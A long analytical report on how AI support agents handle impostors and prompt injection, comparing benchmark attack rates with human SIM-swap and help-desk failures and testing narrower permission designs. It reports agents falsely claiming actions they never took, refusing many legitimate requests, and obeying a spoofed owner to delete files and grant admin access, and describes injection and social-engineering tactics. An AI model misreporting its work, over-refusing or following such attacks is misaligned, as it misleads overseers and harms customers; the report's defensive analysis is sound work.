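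The models in this study are about two years old, and the two tests contain only 50 scenarios. CRAFT had access to the whole policy, which a company might keep private, although customers can usually look up the refund rules. However, CRAFT carried nothing over from one attempt to the next, so a persistent human attacker might have done better.

### An impostor in the support chat

*DUMA-Bench* (Aleksandrov, Kochnev and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on eight kinds of work, including customer support, email and marketing. Most of the models were newer than the ones CRAFT attacked. The agent either worked alone or talked with a simulated user, who could sometimes act on the system too. The attack success rate was 26.9% without an active user and 41.1% with one.

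In most tasks, the user was an ordinary customer or employee, and the danger came from a document, a colleague's note or a misleading tool. The effect of adding a user varied widely. In the marketing tasks, where the attacker wanted the agent to send phishing messages, the rate rose from 2.2% to 61.5%. In tasks where the agent read a mailbox containing a poisoned email, the rate fell slightly, from 61.0% to 57.9%. Conversations with a user were about twice as long, and the researchers did not separate the effect of length from the effect of the user.

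Three of the tasks resemble Ana's case. The agent has account records, a tool for verifying identity, and the power to pay refunds and change email addresses. In one task, a supposedly important customer demands an urgent refund without an identity check. In another, a caller claims that a manager has authorized a change of email address. The third is a control, in which an honest customer passes the check and asks for a refund. Ordinary software then grades the agent by examining the records, so an agent that sounds cautious but pays the refund anyway fails.

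On these identity-spoofing tasks, the attack success rate rose from 4.0% without an active user to 16.9% with one. The 16.9% average includes the control, in which the customer is honest. If agents always handled that customer correctly, the rate for the two real attacks would be about 25%.

Models varied widely around that average. Across all eight kinds of work, GPT-5's rate rose from 25.7% to 64.7% when a user was present, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose only from 5.0% to 8.6%. The GPT-5 models ran with as little reasoning as their settings allowed, which may have worsened their results. In a separate analysis of nine models that left out the GPT-5 family, agents failed the identity-spoofing tasks only about 5% of the time. More powerful models were not always safer. Claude Opus 4.5's rate was 16.4%, higher than that of either smaller model in its family.

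Two attack scenarios are too few to establish how these models would treat impostors in general, and newer models have replaced most of the 14. The number of trials is also unclear. Aleksandrov and colleagues describe 35 tasks with five runs each, but the 1,960 trials they report for each condition would cover only 28 tasks per model at five runs each. For identity fraud, they recommend a mandatory verification step that a conversation can't influence, but they did not test one.

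### Confidence tricks on personal agents

The broadest test so far of lying to agents concerns personal agents, which manage messages, payments and passwords for one owner. *SEA* (He, Han and colleagues, 2026) contains 320 tasks, half in Chinese and half in English, built with help from anti-fraud specialists. The attacker, played by GPT-5.4 throughout, can only send messages. It might pose as a relative in an emergency, ask for a small payment and then larger ones, and change its approach when the agent refuses. An attack succeeds if money or login details leave the owner's accounts.

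The researchers ran every task twice, once with lies alone and once with prompt injection added to the attacker's messages, such as an instruction to ignore the safety rules. They also tested two models with a safety prompt containing five extra rules, one of which was to confirm the requester's identity through a separate channel before any transfer. The table gives attack success rates for some of the models. The last column shows how many legitimate requests each agent completed in a separate test.

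| Model | Chinese, lies only | Chinese, with injection | English, lies only | English, with injection | Legitimate Chinese requests completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 | 16.9% | 42.5% | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| GPT-5.4 | 18.1% | 68.8% | 43.1% | 72.5% | 27.5% |
| GPT-5.4 with safety prompt | 0.6% | 45.0% | 16.3% | 70.6% | 27.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 35.0% | 15.6% | 40.6% | 23.8% | 62.5% |
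| GLM-5 | 61.8% | 56.2% | 53.7% | 23.8% | 100% |
| GLM-5 with safety prompt | 36.9% | 50.0% | 35.0% | 21.3% | 90.0% |
| DeepSeek-v4 | 75.0% | 82.5% | 72.5% | 83.8% | 95.0% |

When GPT-5.4 was given the safety prompt, lies alone succeeded in one of 160 tasks in Chinese, but 72 of the 160 attacks succeeded when injection was added. A company that tested only lies might have concluded that its agent was almost immune. The same prompt also worked less well in English, so a test in one language is poor evidence about customers who write in another.

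Adding injection had the opposite effect on Claude Opus 4.6. Attacks became less successful, perhaps because an obvious attempt at manipulation made the model more cautious about the rest of the conversation. Resisting lies and resisting planted instructions therefore seem to be separate abilities, and a support agent needs both.

In Chinese, where its rate was low, GPT-5.4 also refused 45% of legitimate requests, and 55% with the safety prompt. A support agent that behaved this way would protect accounts partly by refusing many requests, including legitimate ones from the accounts' owners.

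The agents' standard instructions told them to verify suspicious requests through independent channels, yet no model checked more than 32% of the claims it could have verified. GPT-6 checked 13.8%, so its relatively good result came mostly from general caution. Some agents also reported actions they had not taken. Claude Opus 4.6 made 195 such claims on the Chinese tasks. In one example, an agent said it had called the police when it had not used any tool. A company that wants to know whether its agent checked a customer's identity therefore has to look at the record of tool calls, because the agent's own account may be false.

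A model can refuse a suspicious request without knowing what is wrong with it. *Beyond Detection* (Xu, Zafar and colleagues, 2026) reports that models advising people about possible housing scams sometimes intervened but misidentified the problem. A support agent needs to identify the problem correctly because it should respond differently to a customer who has no proof of identity than to one whose proof is false.

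Checking the attacker's story helped only when the person who answered was honest. In the easier tasks, the agent could call the relative, who would deny the story. Attack success rose sharply in tasks where the agent couldn't reach anyone, and in the hardest tasks the attacker's accomplices answered. In one conversation, DeepSeek-v4 tried all five ways of verifying the story, received a false confirmation each time and paid out $6,550.

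He and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, against attacks that became harder as it learned. The share of attacks that succeeded on the Chinese tasks fell from 84.3% to 38.8%. The model still completed 87.5% of legitimate requests, and it verified most of those first. This supports the view that training can make agents more trustworthy, although a rate of 38.8% would be far too high for an agent that controls accounts.

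The exact percentages don't apply to support agents. A personal agent can check a story by phoning its owner's mother, but a support agent depends on codes and company records. A thief has less to explain to a support agent, because changing an email address is a routine request, while a relative who suddenly needs money is a familiar warning sign. Support agents can also have stronger protections than the simulated apps, which lacked multi-factor login and payment delays. Either might have stopped some of the attacks.

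Two of the findings probably do carry over. An agent that has a verification tool and an instruction to use it may still not use it, as also happened with older models in the CRAFT shop test. An agent that resists one kind of attack may also fail against a combination. A third finding, that several agents made larger concessions after a small one, may carry over too. In *Agent-to-Agent Synthetic Social Engineering on the Web* (Boots, 2026), reminding a small model of an earlier, limited agreement raised the rate of unauthorized requests from 43.3% to 96.7%.

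### Asking the suspect account to vouch for itself

An agent can carry out an identity check that tells it nothing about who it is dealing with. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave six agents email accounts, chat access and control of their own machines, and let twenty researchers try to mislead them for two weeks. One researcher emailed two agents that ran on Claude Opus 4.6. He claimed to be their owner and warned that an impostor had taken over the owner's email and chat accounts.

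Both agents refused to follow the email, which was right because its claim was false. But they decided this by messaging the owner's chat account and accepting the reply that it still belonged to the owner. A thief in control of that account would have sent the same reply. The agents then endorsed each other's reasoning, which made them sound more certain but added no evidence.

A shop makes the same mistake if it sends Ana's code to a mailbox that a thief has already taken over. The agents rejected the photograph and the answers to personal questions that the researcher offered, because he was choosing what counted as proof. Their reasoning was sound, but an owner who really had lost both accounts would have had no way to convince them.

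In another case, a researcher changed his display name to match the owner's. The agent, which ran on the Kimi K2.5 model, noticed in the existing conversation that the account's permanent ID number was wrong. But when he opened a new private chat, it accepted the name and followed his instructions to delete its own files and give him administrator access. Ordinary software that checked the ID number before every privileged action would have blocked him both times.

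Another agent refused to reveal a social security number, then disclosed it when someone asked for the whole email thread that contained it. Forbidding a support agent to read out certain details therefore offers little protection if the agent can still send the record that contains them.

These cases show that such failures can happen but don't measure how often they do. The agents had far more freedom than a shop would normally allow, including the ability to rewrite their own instructions. The study also recorded successes. One agent refused repeated requests to forge the sender of an email, and another refused to alter stored messages directly even though it had the technical access.

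### Why attackers who adapt matter more

Most tests use a fixed set of attacks, which makes it easy to compare models but can make a defense look much stronger than it is. Suppose a filter blocks 990 of the 1,000 attacks in a public test, so that the attack success rate is 1%. A thief who runs the same 1,000 attacks will find the ten that work and can then use only those, so his success rate could be close to 100% until the company notices.

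A real attacker can also study the defense before choosing an attack. Zenity's attack on Agentforce, for example, got around Salesforce's list of trusted web addresses. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) found that stronger adaptive attacks got past defenses against both prompt injection and attempts to make models drop their rules.

Public competitions come closer to real conditions because attackers can see how an agent responds and change their approach. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes one that ran from March 8 to April 6, 2025. Contestants attacked anonymous agents that were powered by 22 models and had simulated tools. They either talked to the agents or hid instructions in material the agents would read. The sponsors included Britain's AI Security Institute, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

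OpenAI's o3 joined that competition late, which illustrates the problem with fixed tests. The organizers warned that the late entry may have inflated the success rate of attacks against it. By then, contestants had presumably learned what worked on the other models. If so, the same model would have looked safer in the first week than in the last.

A later competition produced a reusable test. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a collection of 2,679 successful attacks covering 41 kinds of harmful behavior. For some combinations of model and behavior, nobody had found a successful attack. This is encouraging, though someone might have found one with more time.

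The organizers gave AI companies the full data on attacks against their own models so that they could strengthen those models. That is a good use of the data, but it makes the same attacks less informative about later models, because a model trained on last year's successful attacks will probably resist them. A new competition would provide better evidence of how such a model handles attacks that nobody has thought of yet.

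Success rates also depend on who designs the attacks. When He and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B, plans written by people succeeded 84.3% of the time, compared with at most 31.3% for plans that language models wrote from a short description. The machine-written plans asked for too much at once or mentioned facts that didn't fit the victim. Specially trained attack models may do much better, but an automated attacker's low success rate doesn't show that an agent would resist an experienced fraudster.

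### Prompt injection rates in 2026

AI companies now publish some of their own measurements. VentureBeat reports a large difference between settings for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. The model behind Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 was released in June, and Digital Applied (2026) gives a figure for it from Anthropic's system card, the document that describes a model's safety tests. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports the August results for GPT-5.6. A direct attack comes from the user, while an indirect one is hidden in material such as an email or a web page.

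| Model | Setting | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Restricted coding tasks | 0% in 200 attempts |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a computer screen | 17.8% in one attempt; 78.6% within 200 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 with added safeguards | Operating a computer screen | 57.1% within 200 attempts |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Coding, adaptive attacks | 2.09% |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Coding, adaptive attacks | 0.41% |
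| GPT-5.6 Sol | Direct attacks by an automated attacker | About 0.05% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Indirect attacks | 3.77% |

A single attempt against Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 17.8% of the time, but with persistence, an attacker succeeded at least once in 200 attempts 78.6% of the time. If attempts were independent and each had a 17.8% chance, ten would be enough to succeed about 86% of the time. The attempts were therefore not independent, and attacks failed every time in some scenarios while succeeding early in others. A company could use such results to find which tasks are weak, much as it can use repeated runs with honest customers to find which requests an agent handles consistently.

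The setting mattered even more. The same model resisted every attack in restricted coding tasks but often failed when it operated a screen. If a support agent works by clicking through the web pages that human staff use, a good result from a coding test is weak evidence that it will resist attacks.

The clearest sign of progress is the fall from 2.09% to 0.41% between two of Anthropic's models, released within a few months of each other, on the same kind of test. Anthropic also reports that Mythos 5 achieved the best result yet on an outside prompt injection test by Gray Swan. But it describes the model's overall vulnerability to attacks on agents as broadly comparable to that of Opus 4.8, so the fall to 0.41% may be specific to coding.

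OpenAI's figures are similarly uneven. GPT-5.6 Sol failed against about 0.05% of direct attacks but about 3.7% of indirect ones, such as the planted delivery note. Two other versions of GPT-5.6 did slightly better on indirect attacks, failing against 3.32% and 2.94%. TechRepublic points out that these are shares of attempts in OpenAI's test environments, not the chance of a breach in a working product.

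In December 2025, Fortune (2025) quoted OpenAI as saying that prompt injection was "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", and comparing it to scams and social engineering. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns, in its section on alignment (whether the model behaves as intended), that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings. The same is true of security tests.

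### Whether any rate is low enough for login changes

The 0.05% rate is less reassuring than it looks because it covers direct attempts to override the agent's instructions, which many thieves don't need to make. The Instagram attackers, for example, simply asked for a new email address.

Even if the rate did apply to login changes, a thief who tried 10,000 accounts once each would take over about five of them. At GPT-5.6 Sol's rate for indirect attacks, he would take over 377 accounts if he could get the agent to read a planted instruction every time.

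The tests closest to login changes show much higher failure rates. Agents failed 16.9% of the identity-spoofing trials in DUMA-Bench, and even the strongest agent in the CRAFT shop test skipped authentication in 2.5% of attempts. Newer models might improve on both figures, although attackers using only lies breached GPT-6, the newest model in any of these experiments on deception, in 16.9% of SEA's Chinese tasks.

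The 0.6% for GPT-5.4 with its safety prompt is the best result against lies, but it comes from only 160 tasks, so the true rate could be about 3%. The rate also did not stay this low when the attacker added injection, and the agent refused more than half of the legitimate requests. No agent in these experiments kept the success rates of both kinds of attack very low while still serving honest customers well.

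None of these experiments tested the arrangement that a careful company would use, in which a capable model talks with the customer and ordinary software refuses to change a login without proof of identity. A thief would then have to get past the software's identity check as well as persuade the model. The published rates cover only the model's part of that protection, and the natural comparison is with human support staff, who can also be persuaded.

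## How human support staff fare with the same privileges

Companies already trust fallible people to reset passwords, move phone numbers and open customers' records. How much this supports trusting AI agents depends on how often staff fail and how companies have responded to those failures.

### Fifty calls to phone companies

The best measurement comes from mobile phone carriers. A SIM card ties a phone number to a phone, and a carrier's staff can move the number to a new card if the old one is lost or faulty. In a SIM swap attack, a thief poses as the customer and persuades staff to move the number to his own card. He then receives the customer's calls and texts, including login codes.

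Lee, Kaiser and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study of Wireless Carrier Authentication for SIM Swaps*, tested how easily a thief could get carrier staff to move a victim's phone number to a new SIM card. The Princeton researchers opened 50 prepaid accounts, ten at each of five US carriers, and used each one for at least a week so that it had a call history. Between May and July 2019, research assistants phoned customer service about every account, saying that their service kept cutting out and that they had a new SIM card to try. They played a thief who started with only the victim's name and phone number. When staff asked for something the thief couldn't know, such as a PIN, the assistants claimed to have forgotten it or gave a wrong answer.

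The thief got the number in 39 of the 50 calls.

| Carrier | Successful swaps in 10 calls | How the caller got through |
|---|---|---|
| AT&T | 10 | Details of the last payment (8), recent calls (2) |
| T-Mobile | 10 | Recent calls (10) |
| Verizon | 10 | Recent calls (9), details of the last payment (1) |
| Tracfone | 6 | No correct answer; staff made the change anyway |
| US Mobile | 3 | No correct answer; staff made the change anyway |

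At AT&T, T-Mobile and Verizon, the procedure itself was the problem. Staff asked for a PIN first, but when the caller failed they moved on to easier questions and accepted one right answer. A thief can set up that answer in advance by buying a refill card in a shop and adding credit to the victim's account, which requires no login. He then knows the date and amount of the last payment. He can also trick the victim into phoning a number he knows, then name it as a recent call. On four occasions staff accepted an incoming call as proof, so a thief could have phoned the victim himself.

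At Tracfone and US Mobile, the callers couldn't answer any question correctly, but staff still moved the number in 9 of 20 calls. Lee and colleagues conclude that the carriers' software let staff make changes even when the caller had not passed a check. Some staff also helped callers answer the questions. One AT&T employee let a caller keep guessing a date and indicated whether the guesses were getting closer.

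The researchers call their success rate a lower bound, because their callers applied no pressure, faked no caller ID and used no personal data bought online. That seems right for the swaps that relied on a refill card or on staff skipping the check. It is less certain for the 21 swaps that relied on recent calls, because the same assistant played both thief and victim, so the study doesn't show how often a real victim would be tricked. The study also covers only prepaid accounts, though the researchers made one call about a contract account at each of three carriers and found tentative signs of stricter checks at some.

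The study matters to companies other than carriers because many of them text login codes to customers. Lee and colleagues examined 145 websites that do this and found 17 where a thief with the victim's number could take over an account without knowing the password. Nine of the 17 left the weakness in place after the researchers reported it. Suppose a shop requires its support agent to text Ana a code before changing her email address. Ordinary software checks the code, but the check still depends on someone at Ana's phone company refusing to move her number to a thief's phone.

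### Staff who took bribes

Some employees misuse their access knowingly. In May 2025, the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase (2025) announced that criminals had paid a small group of overseas support staff to copy customer data. The theft affected less than 1% of the customers who trade on the exchange in a month, and Weiss and Roberts (2025) put the number affected at tens of thousands. The criminals used the data to trick customers into sending them money, and demanded $20 million from the company. Coinbase refused, promised to reimburse those customers, and offered a $20 million reward for information leading to the criminals' arrest and conviction.

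Coinbase expected the breach to cost between $180 million and $400 million, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Coinbase Reveals Insider Bribery Scheme Led to Data Breach, Potential $400M Cost* (2025). The staff only had to read and copy records to cause that loss, without changing any accounts. Most companies rank the ability to read and copy records among the least dangerous privileges.

Coinbase's support staff worked for outside vendors and reportedly earned less than $5,000 a year, as White notes in a newsletter on the cryptocurrency industry, so a criminal could easily afford to offer one of them a year's pay. *Coinbase disclosed a data breach after an extortion attempt* (Paganini, 2025) reports that Coinbase had caught support staff opening data improperly in the months before the extortion demand, dismissed them and increased its fraud monitoring, but by then the criminals had the data.

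An AI agent doesn't take bribes, so replacing these staff with agents would have closed off this particular route. A narrower permission would also have mostly closed it. If employees could open a record only after that customer had passed an identity check in the current call, a bribed employee could copy the records of customers who happened to call, but couldn't search for wealthy ones.

Phone companies have had the same trouble. PhoneArena's *T-Mobile issues unsatisfying statement about employees receiving SIM swap offers* quotes a text message that offered a T-Mobile employee $300 for each swap. Other thieves stole employees' logins, sometimes by posing as the company's technical support. Commsrisk describes an internal T-Mobile report that counted 478 customer accounts attacked with one employee's credentials. That employee may only have been tricked over the phone. As with the tokens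 stolen from Drift, the harm came from how many accounts one credential could open.

### A help desk that allegedly didn't ask

Clorox, the American maker of cleaning products, paid the IT services company Cognizant from 2013 to 2023 to run its internal help desk, which reset employees' passwords and two-factor login. Today's General Counsel's *Clorox Sues Cognizant After Hack Exposes Lapses in Identity Verification* reports that Cognizant's staff were supposed to confirm a caller's identity through a Clorox system called MyID and notify the relevant people after every reset.

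Clorox alleges that in August 2023 a criminal called the help desk twice in one day, posing as the same employee, and succeeded both times. On the second call he mentioned trouble connecting to the company's network, and the desk reset his password, according to Business Today (2025). Clorox puts its losses at $380 million, including more than $49 million for repairs and hundreds of millions in sales lost while shelves were empty.

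Clorox's complaint against Cognizant, quoted in Security Boulevard's *Cognizant Agents Gave Hackers Passwords, Clorox Says in Lawsuit* (2025), says Cognizant handed over credentials with "no authentication questions asked". Clorox says it has recordings. In a statement reported by SecurityWeek, Cognizant replied that Clorox had hired it for a narrow set of help desk services, which it performed reasonably, and that Clorox's own security was inept.

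No court has decided who is right. Atkins (2026), in *Cognizant Must Face Clorox's $380M Suit Over Login Sharing*, reports that in March 2026 a California judge dismissed a claim of intentional misrepresentation but let most of the lawsuit proceed. Clorox's account, if accurate, also counts somewhat against Clorox, because support staff could apparently reset a password without using the company's system for checking identity. A reset tool that stayed locked until MyID confirmed the caller would have prevented the resets on both calls, however careless the support worker was.

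### What companies and regulators changed

T-Mobile was the first carrier known to act on the Princeton study. In January 2020 it told the researchers that it no longer accepted recent calls as proof of identity. The change removed a question that staff had been asking as instructed, so it didn't require better employees.

The Federal Communications Commission, which regulates American phone companies, did not adopt rules until November 2023. Lee and colleagues say the agency cited their research more than 50 times in those rules. The order, FCC (2023), requires carriers to authenticate customers securely before moving a number and to notify customers immediately of any request to move one. Carriers must also train their staff and have a process for failed identity checks.

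Carriers must ensure that staff who take customers' calls are "unable to access" account data until the customer has been properly authenticated, according to the rule as quoted by the law firm HWG (2023). This requirement closely resembles a customer-bound permission. Lee and colleagues had recommended it, arguing that staff who can see the answers to authentication questions are easily led into giving hints. They also wanted better training but warned that it would not be enough without technical safeguards.

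The order doesn't name any authentication method that carriers must use, so a carrier could choose a poor one and believe it secure. The requirements were also delayed. In July 2024, three days before the first were due, the FCC postponed all of them until another government office had reviewed the record-keeping involved, according to TLP's *FCC Amends SIM Swapping/Port-Out Fraud Compliance Date* (2024).

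T-Mobile nevertheless reports that successful SIM swaps have fallen by more than 99% since 2022 (Keverenge, 2026, *T-Mobile says it's winning the fight against SIM swap attacks*). It credits tighter identity checks, biometric verification and two features that protect a number from being moved. It also replaced employees' passwords with physical security keys, and says that thefts of employee logins through phishing fell by more than 99%. In 2025 it again let customers move their own numbers through its app, an option it had restricted in 2022.

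T-Mobile reported these percentages itself, without the underlying counts. It made several changes at once, so outsiders can't tell which worked, and some thieves may have moved to other carriers. But a fall that large is hard to explain by staff getting better at judging callers. Nearly all the changes T-Mobile listed reduce its reliance on employees' judgment, and the security keys work even when an employee believes the thief.

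Coinbase dismissed the staff involved and says it also reinforced its controls. Dismissal is a weak remedy when their replacements have the same access and wage.

This record gives little support to the idea that an agent should hold broad standing privileges because people do. People with those privileges failed, often badly, and the most successful remedy on record made the privileges harder to misuse without requiring staff to become harder to fool. The record does support the more modest argument that a company with equally good checks may not need an infallible agent, since T-Mobile cut fraud without making its staff infallible.

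### Where people and agents differ

An employee who spends ten minutes on each call can handle about 48 calls in an eight-hour shift, so even if they believe every caller, they can give away no more than about 48 accounts a day. An agent holding 1,000 ten-minute conversations at once can handle 6,000 an hour. The company can limit the agent's account changes, but it has to choose to do so, whereas the time each call takes limits the employee automatically.

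Copies of an agent are also likely to share a weakness. Suppose a story fools a human employee 5% of the time, and 1,000 thieves each try it on a different employee. They will steal about 50 accounts. Now suppose the story has a 5% chance of working on the company's agent, and that if it works once, it works every time. The average loss is still 50 accounts, but the company will lose either none or all 1,000.

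When a procedure is faulty, the human staff who follow it can fail as uniformly as copies of an AI model. The same script worked in all 30 calls to AT&T, T-Mobile and Verizon because everyone who answered was following similar rules. Individual judgment made a visible difference only at the two smaller carriers, where some staff refused the caller and others didn't. A faulty procedure may be easier to fix in an AI agent, since a company can change the agent overnight for every conversation.

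Support staff don't reliably catch suspicious callers. The Princeton callers failed one identity question after another and still got their SIM swaps, usually from staff who moved on to the next question. The man who phoned Clorox's help desk allegedly called again the same day under the same false name. Staff may notice something odd in a voice that no written policy mentions, but they are also trying to help, and most of their callers are honest. Lee and colleagues thought their results fitted a policy of putting convenience ahead of security, which would lead conscientious employees as well as careless ones to let such callers through. AI agents can make the opposite mistake, as GPT-5.4 did when it refused nearly half of the legitimate requests in one test.

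The agent doesn't get tired or take bribes, but the people who configure it or hold its credentials can still be bribed. Moving support work from hundreds of contractors to one agent leaves fewer people to bribe, but makes each of them more useful to a criminal.

The threat of losing their jobs or going to prison should deter people from misusing their access, but it did not stop Coinbase's contractors. Nobody can punish an agent, so responsibility falls on the company that deployed it and perhaps on the vendor that built it. They could dispute that responsibility for years, as happened in the Clorox lawsuit, where Clorox and its contractor were still arguing nearly three years after the attack about who should have kept the attacker out.

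Agents could have an advantage in record-keeping. A company can keep the full text of each conversation and every request the agent made to its systems. Phone calls need recording and transcribing, and an employee who skips a check may leave no trace of it. An early draft of the FCC order required carriers to record each request for a SIM change and how they had authenticated the customer. Software can produce that record automatically from the log of an agent's tool calls.

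### The missing comparison

Lee and colleagues tested only people, while the experiments with deceptive customers, including CRAFT and DUMA-Bench, tested only agents. None of these studies tested both against the same attacks, so they can't show which is safer with a given privilege.

The Princeton calls to the two smaller carriers are most comparable to CRAFT's attacks on a simulated shop, since both tested whether the support agent, human or AI, would act for a customer who had not proved their identity. Staff at Tracfone and US Mobile did so in 9 of 20 calls (45%). The five AI models did so in 2.5% to 31.7% of single attempts, even though CRAFT's lies were more inventive than the Princeton callers'.

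This is only weak evidence that the agents do better. With only 20 calls, the true rate for those staff could plausibly be anywhere from a quarter to two-thirds. They worked for two low-cost carriers in 2019, with real customers waiting, and staff at a bank might do much better. The simulated shop had no queue, its attacker wrote instead of speaking, and all five models had the same short instruction to authenticate first.

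A fair test would give experienced support staff and an agent the same tools and policy, then send them both impostors and honest customers without revealing which were which. It would count the honest customers each turned away as well as the accounts each handed to impostors. Researchers should also repeat the test with software that blocks any change until the customer passes a check. Such software would have blocked the nine SIM swaps at Tracfone and US Mobile, whether a person or an agent had answered the phone.

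## Experiments with narrower permissions

Researchers have built and tested several ways to narrow an AI agent's permissions. Ana's request for a new email address shows how much each one protects, because it can go wrong in at least four ways:

- A stranger with no code claims to be Ana and tells a convincing story.
- Another customer, Ben, proves his own identity and then gives Ana's account number.
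- Someone has planted an instruction in Ana's delivery note, and the agent reads it while helping the real Ana.
- A thief who can read Ana's mailbox passes the identity check in her name.

### Checking every sensitive action

In the simplest design, the agent keeps its broad access, but separate software checks every sensitive action, for example by looking for a record that someone in the conversation entered a correct code. The stranger's conversation has no such record, so the software rejects his request however convincing his story is.

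If the software checks only whether someone has entered a correct code, Ben can change Ana's account by entering the code for his own. The attacks by planted note and by the thief with the mailbox also succeed, because in both cases the software finds a correct code for Ana's account.

AWS's *Secure agent tool usage*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, recommends checking every tool call against a written policy before it runs and passing along the identity of the user who started the request. The policy can then require that the account in the request belong to the customer who entered the code, which blocks Ben's request.

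Christodorescu and colleagues describe ceLLMate, a design for agents that click through web pages. It checks the messages the browser sends to the website instead of the clicks.

### Limiting the agent to one customer

With a customer-bound permission, the tool can only change Ben's own account, even if he types Ana's number, so it doesn't need to compare the accounts separately.

The planted note can still make the agent replace the address Ana asked for with a thief's. Even if she has only asked about a parcel, the note could make the agent do something harmful, such as cancel another order. The thief with access to her mailbox receives the same permission that Ana would.

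### Limiting the agent to one task

With a task-scoped permission, the software lets the agent read only the order Ana is asking about when she wants to know where her parcel is. Because of the note, the model may still request a new email address, but the permission doesn't cover that change. If Ana later asks for a new address herself, the software grants a permission that covers one change and expires after ten minutes.

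Hagverdiyev (2026), in *Compromise Is Not Consequence*, tested whether narrower permissions still work after a planted instruction has fooled the model. Five small models worked through 128 scenarios involving files, calendars, email and payments. Whenever a model chose an action after reading the planted text, Hagverdiyev submitted the same request under several permissions. Because each permission was tested on the same requests, chance differences between runs could not affect the comparison.

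The models chose something outside the user's task in 2,054 of 6,374 valid decisions. With a broad permission, 1,649 of those requests took effect. The rate was 8.9% for the most resistant model and 37.8% for the least resistant. When the permission covered only the actions and records the task needed, none took effect, and the software refused none of the 2,463 legitimate requests.

Hagverdiyev wrote the permissions by hand, and the attacks involved actions or records outside them, so zero successful attacks is the expected result if the software works. The result still shows that the protection did not depend on how easily the model was fooled. But the attacks did not include the hardest version of the planted note, in which the action and the account are correct and only the new email address is wrong.

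### Working out what a task needs

Writing permissions by hand is practical for a shop with twenty kinds of request, but harder for a company whose agents do many kinds of work. Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, tried to automate it. The data consisted of 600 invented requests from six departments of a fictional company. Each had a label listing the fewest permissions it needed, out of 15 such as reading the database or sending email outside the company. Noyan trained a small language model, RoBERTa-large, on 500 requests and tested it on the other 100. The system works out permissions in four steps:

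1. The model reads the task description and estimates how likely the task is to need each permission.
2. Software grants the permissions whose estimates are high enough. The riskiest need an estimate of at least 0.7, and the least risky need 0.3.
3. Software removes any permission that the department is never allowed to have.
4. Fixed rules break up dangerous combinations, such as reading the database and sending data to a website.

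At those thresholds, the model gave 23% of the tasks at least one permission they didn't need and left 21% without at least one they did need. Claude Haiku 4.5, which was given only six examples, granted unneeded permissions in 42% of tasks and omitted needed ones in 11%. Before the experiment, Noyan had decided that a usable system should leave fewer than 10% of tasks without a permission they needed and have a precision (the share of granted permissions that were needed) of at least 0.90. No version met both conditions.

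The study's main result is that the system removed 84.4% of the "attack surface", compared with 27.9% for limits based on department alone. Noyan assigned each permission one to three points for risk, for a total of 31 points across all 15 permissions. The system removed an average of 26.15 points per task. But removing permissions that the task needed also raises the score, so a system that granted nothing would score 100%. Noyan therefore warns against interpreting the score without the rate of missing permissions.

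The permissions were also too coarse for customer support. Answering a question about a parcel requires reading the database, but Noyan's permission to read it doesn't specify which customer's records. Even a perfect prediction of the permissions a task needs could therefore expose every customer's records. In the version Noyan recommends, this permission alone accounted for 34% of the risk from excess grants. Noyan suggests splitting it by data sensitivity.

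Noyan expects the protection to hold as agents become more capable, because an agent can't misuse a credential it doesn't have. This is true of the credentials the system withholds. But no agent took part in the experiment, which measured only how well a classifier labelled ordinary requests. A more capable agent might do more damage with an unnecessary permission, or find a harmful way to combine permissions it needs. It might also break into the software that holds the other credentials, a possibility Noyan acknowledges.

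A proper test would keep the permissions the same and run increasingly capable agents under attack. Hagverdiyev's results are encouraging because the limits worked equally well for models that differed fourfold in how often they caused harm under a broad permission. But all five models were small and far less capable than the ones companies now use as agents.

### Fixing the details of the request

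If the permission covers any change of email address, the planted note can still cause the agent to enter a different address from the one the user gave. *Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with PAuth, a system that permits only the particular change the user described.

Suppose Ana asks the shop to change her address to ana@new.example. PAuth sends her message to the shop's server, where a separate language model translates it into a short program. That model never reads order records, so the planted note can't affect it. Ordinary software then uses the program to derive a rule that specifies one expected change, setting the address on Ana's account to ana@new.example. If the note causes the agent to submit a different address, the request doesn't match the rule and the server prompts Ana to confirm it.

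Some details aren't known until the work is under way. In one of the paper's examples, a user wants to pay a quarter of a credit card balance from a bank account. The card company digitally signs the balance it reports, so the agent cannot alter the figure on its way to the bank. If the balance is $1,200, the bank accepts a $300 payment but asks the user about one of $301.

Sharma and colleagues tested PAuth on 100 tasks and 634 improper requests. They wrote the improper requests themselves instead of trying to trick an agent into making them, which seems reasonable because the check works the same way whatever caused the request. Each request changed an amount or recipient, used an unrelated tool or skipped a condition. PAuth stopped all 634 improper requests and completed 71 of the tasks without interrupting the user. The other 29 tasks were vague or referred to information stored elsewhere,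 and PAuth completed all of them once the researchers added the missing details.

### Keeping planted text away from the tools

A different approach lets the agent read the delivery note but prevents the note from influencing which tools it uses. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) describes the best-known example, CaMeL, which divides the work between two models. One reads only the user's request and writes a program to carry it out. The other reads emails, web pages and records but has no tools.

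Suppose Ana asks to change her email address and wants to know where her parcel is. The planning model uses her message to write a program that fetches the order, gets the delivery status from the reading model, saves the new address and replies. The planted note may cause the reading model to return a false delivery status. But the program takes the email address from Ana's message, so the note cannot change it or add another step.

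CaMeL also tracks where each piece of data came from, and a policy can keep data from an untrusted source out of a sensitive action. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that writing the plan as code lets engineers analyze it with ordinary security methods before it runs. This depends on tools with a clear meaning, such as "change email address".

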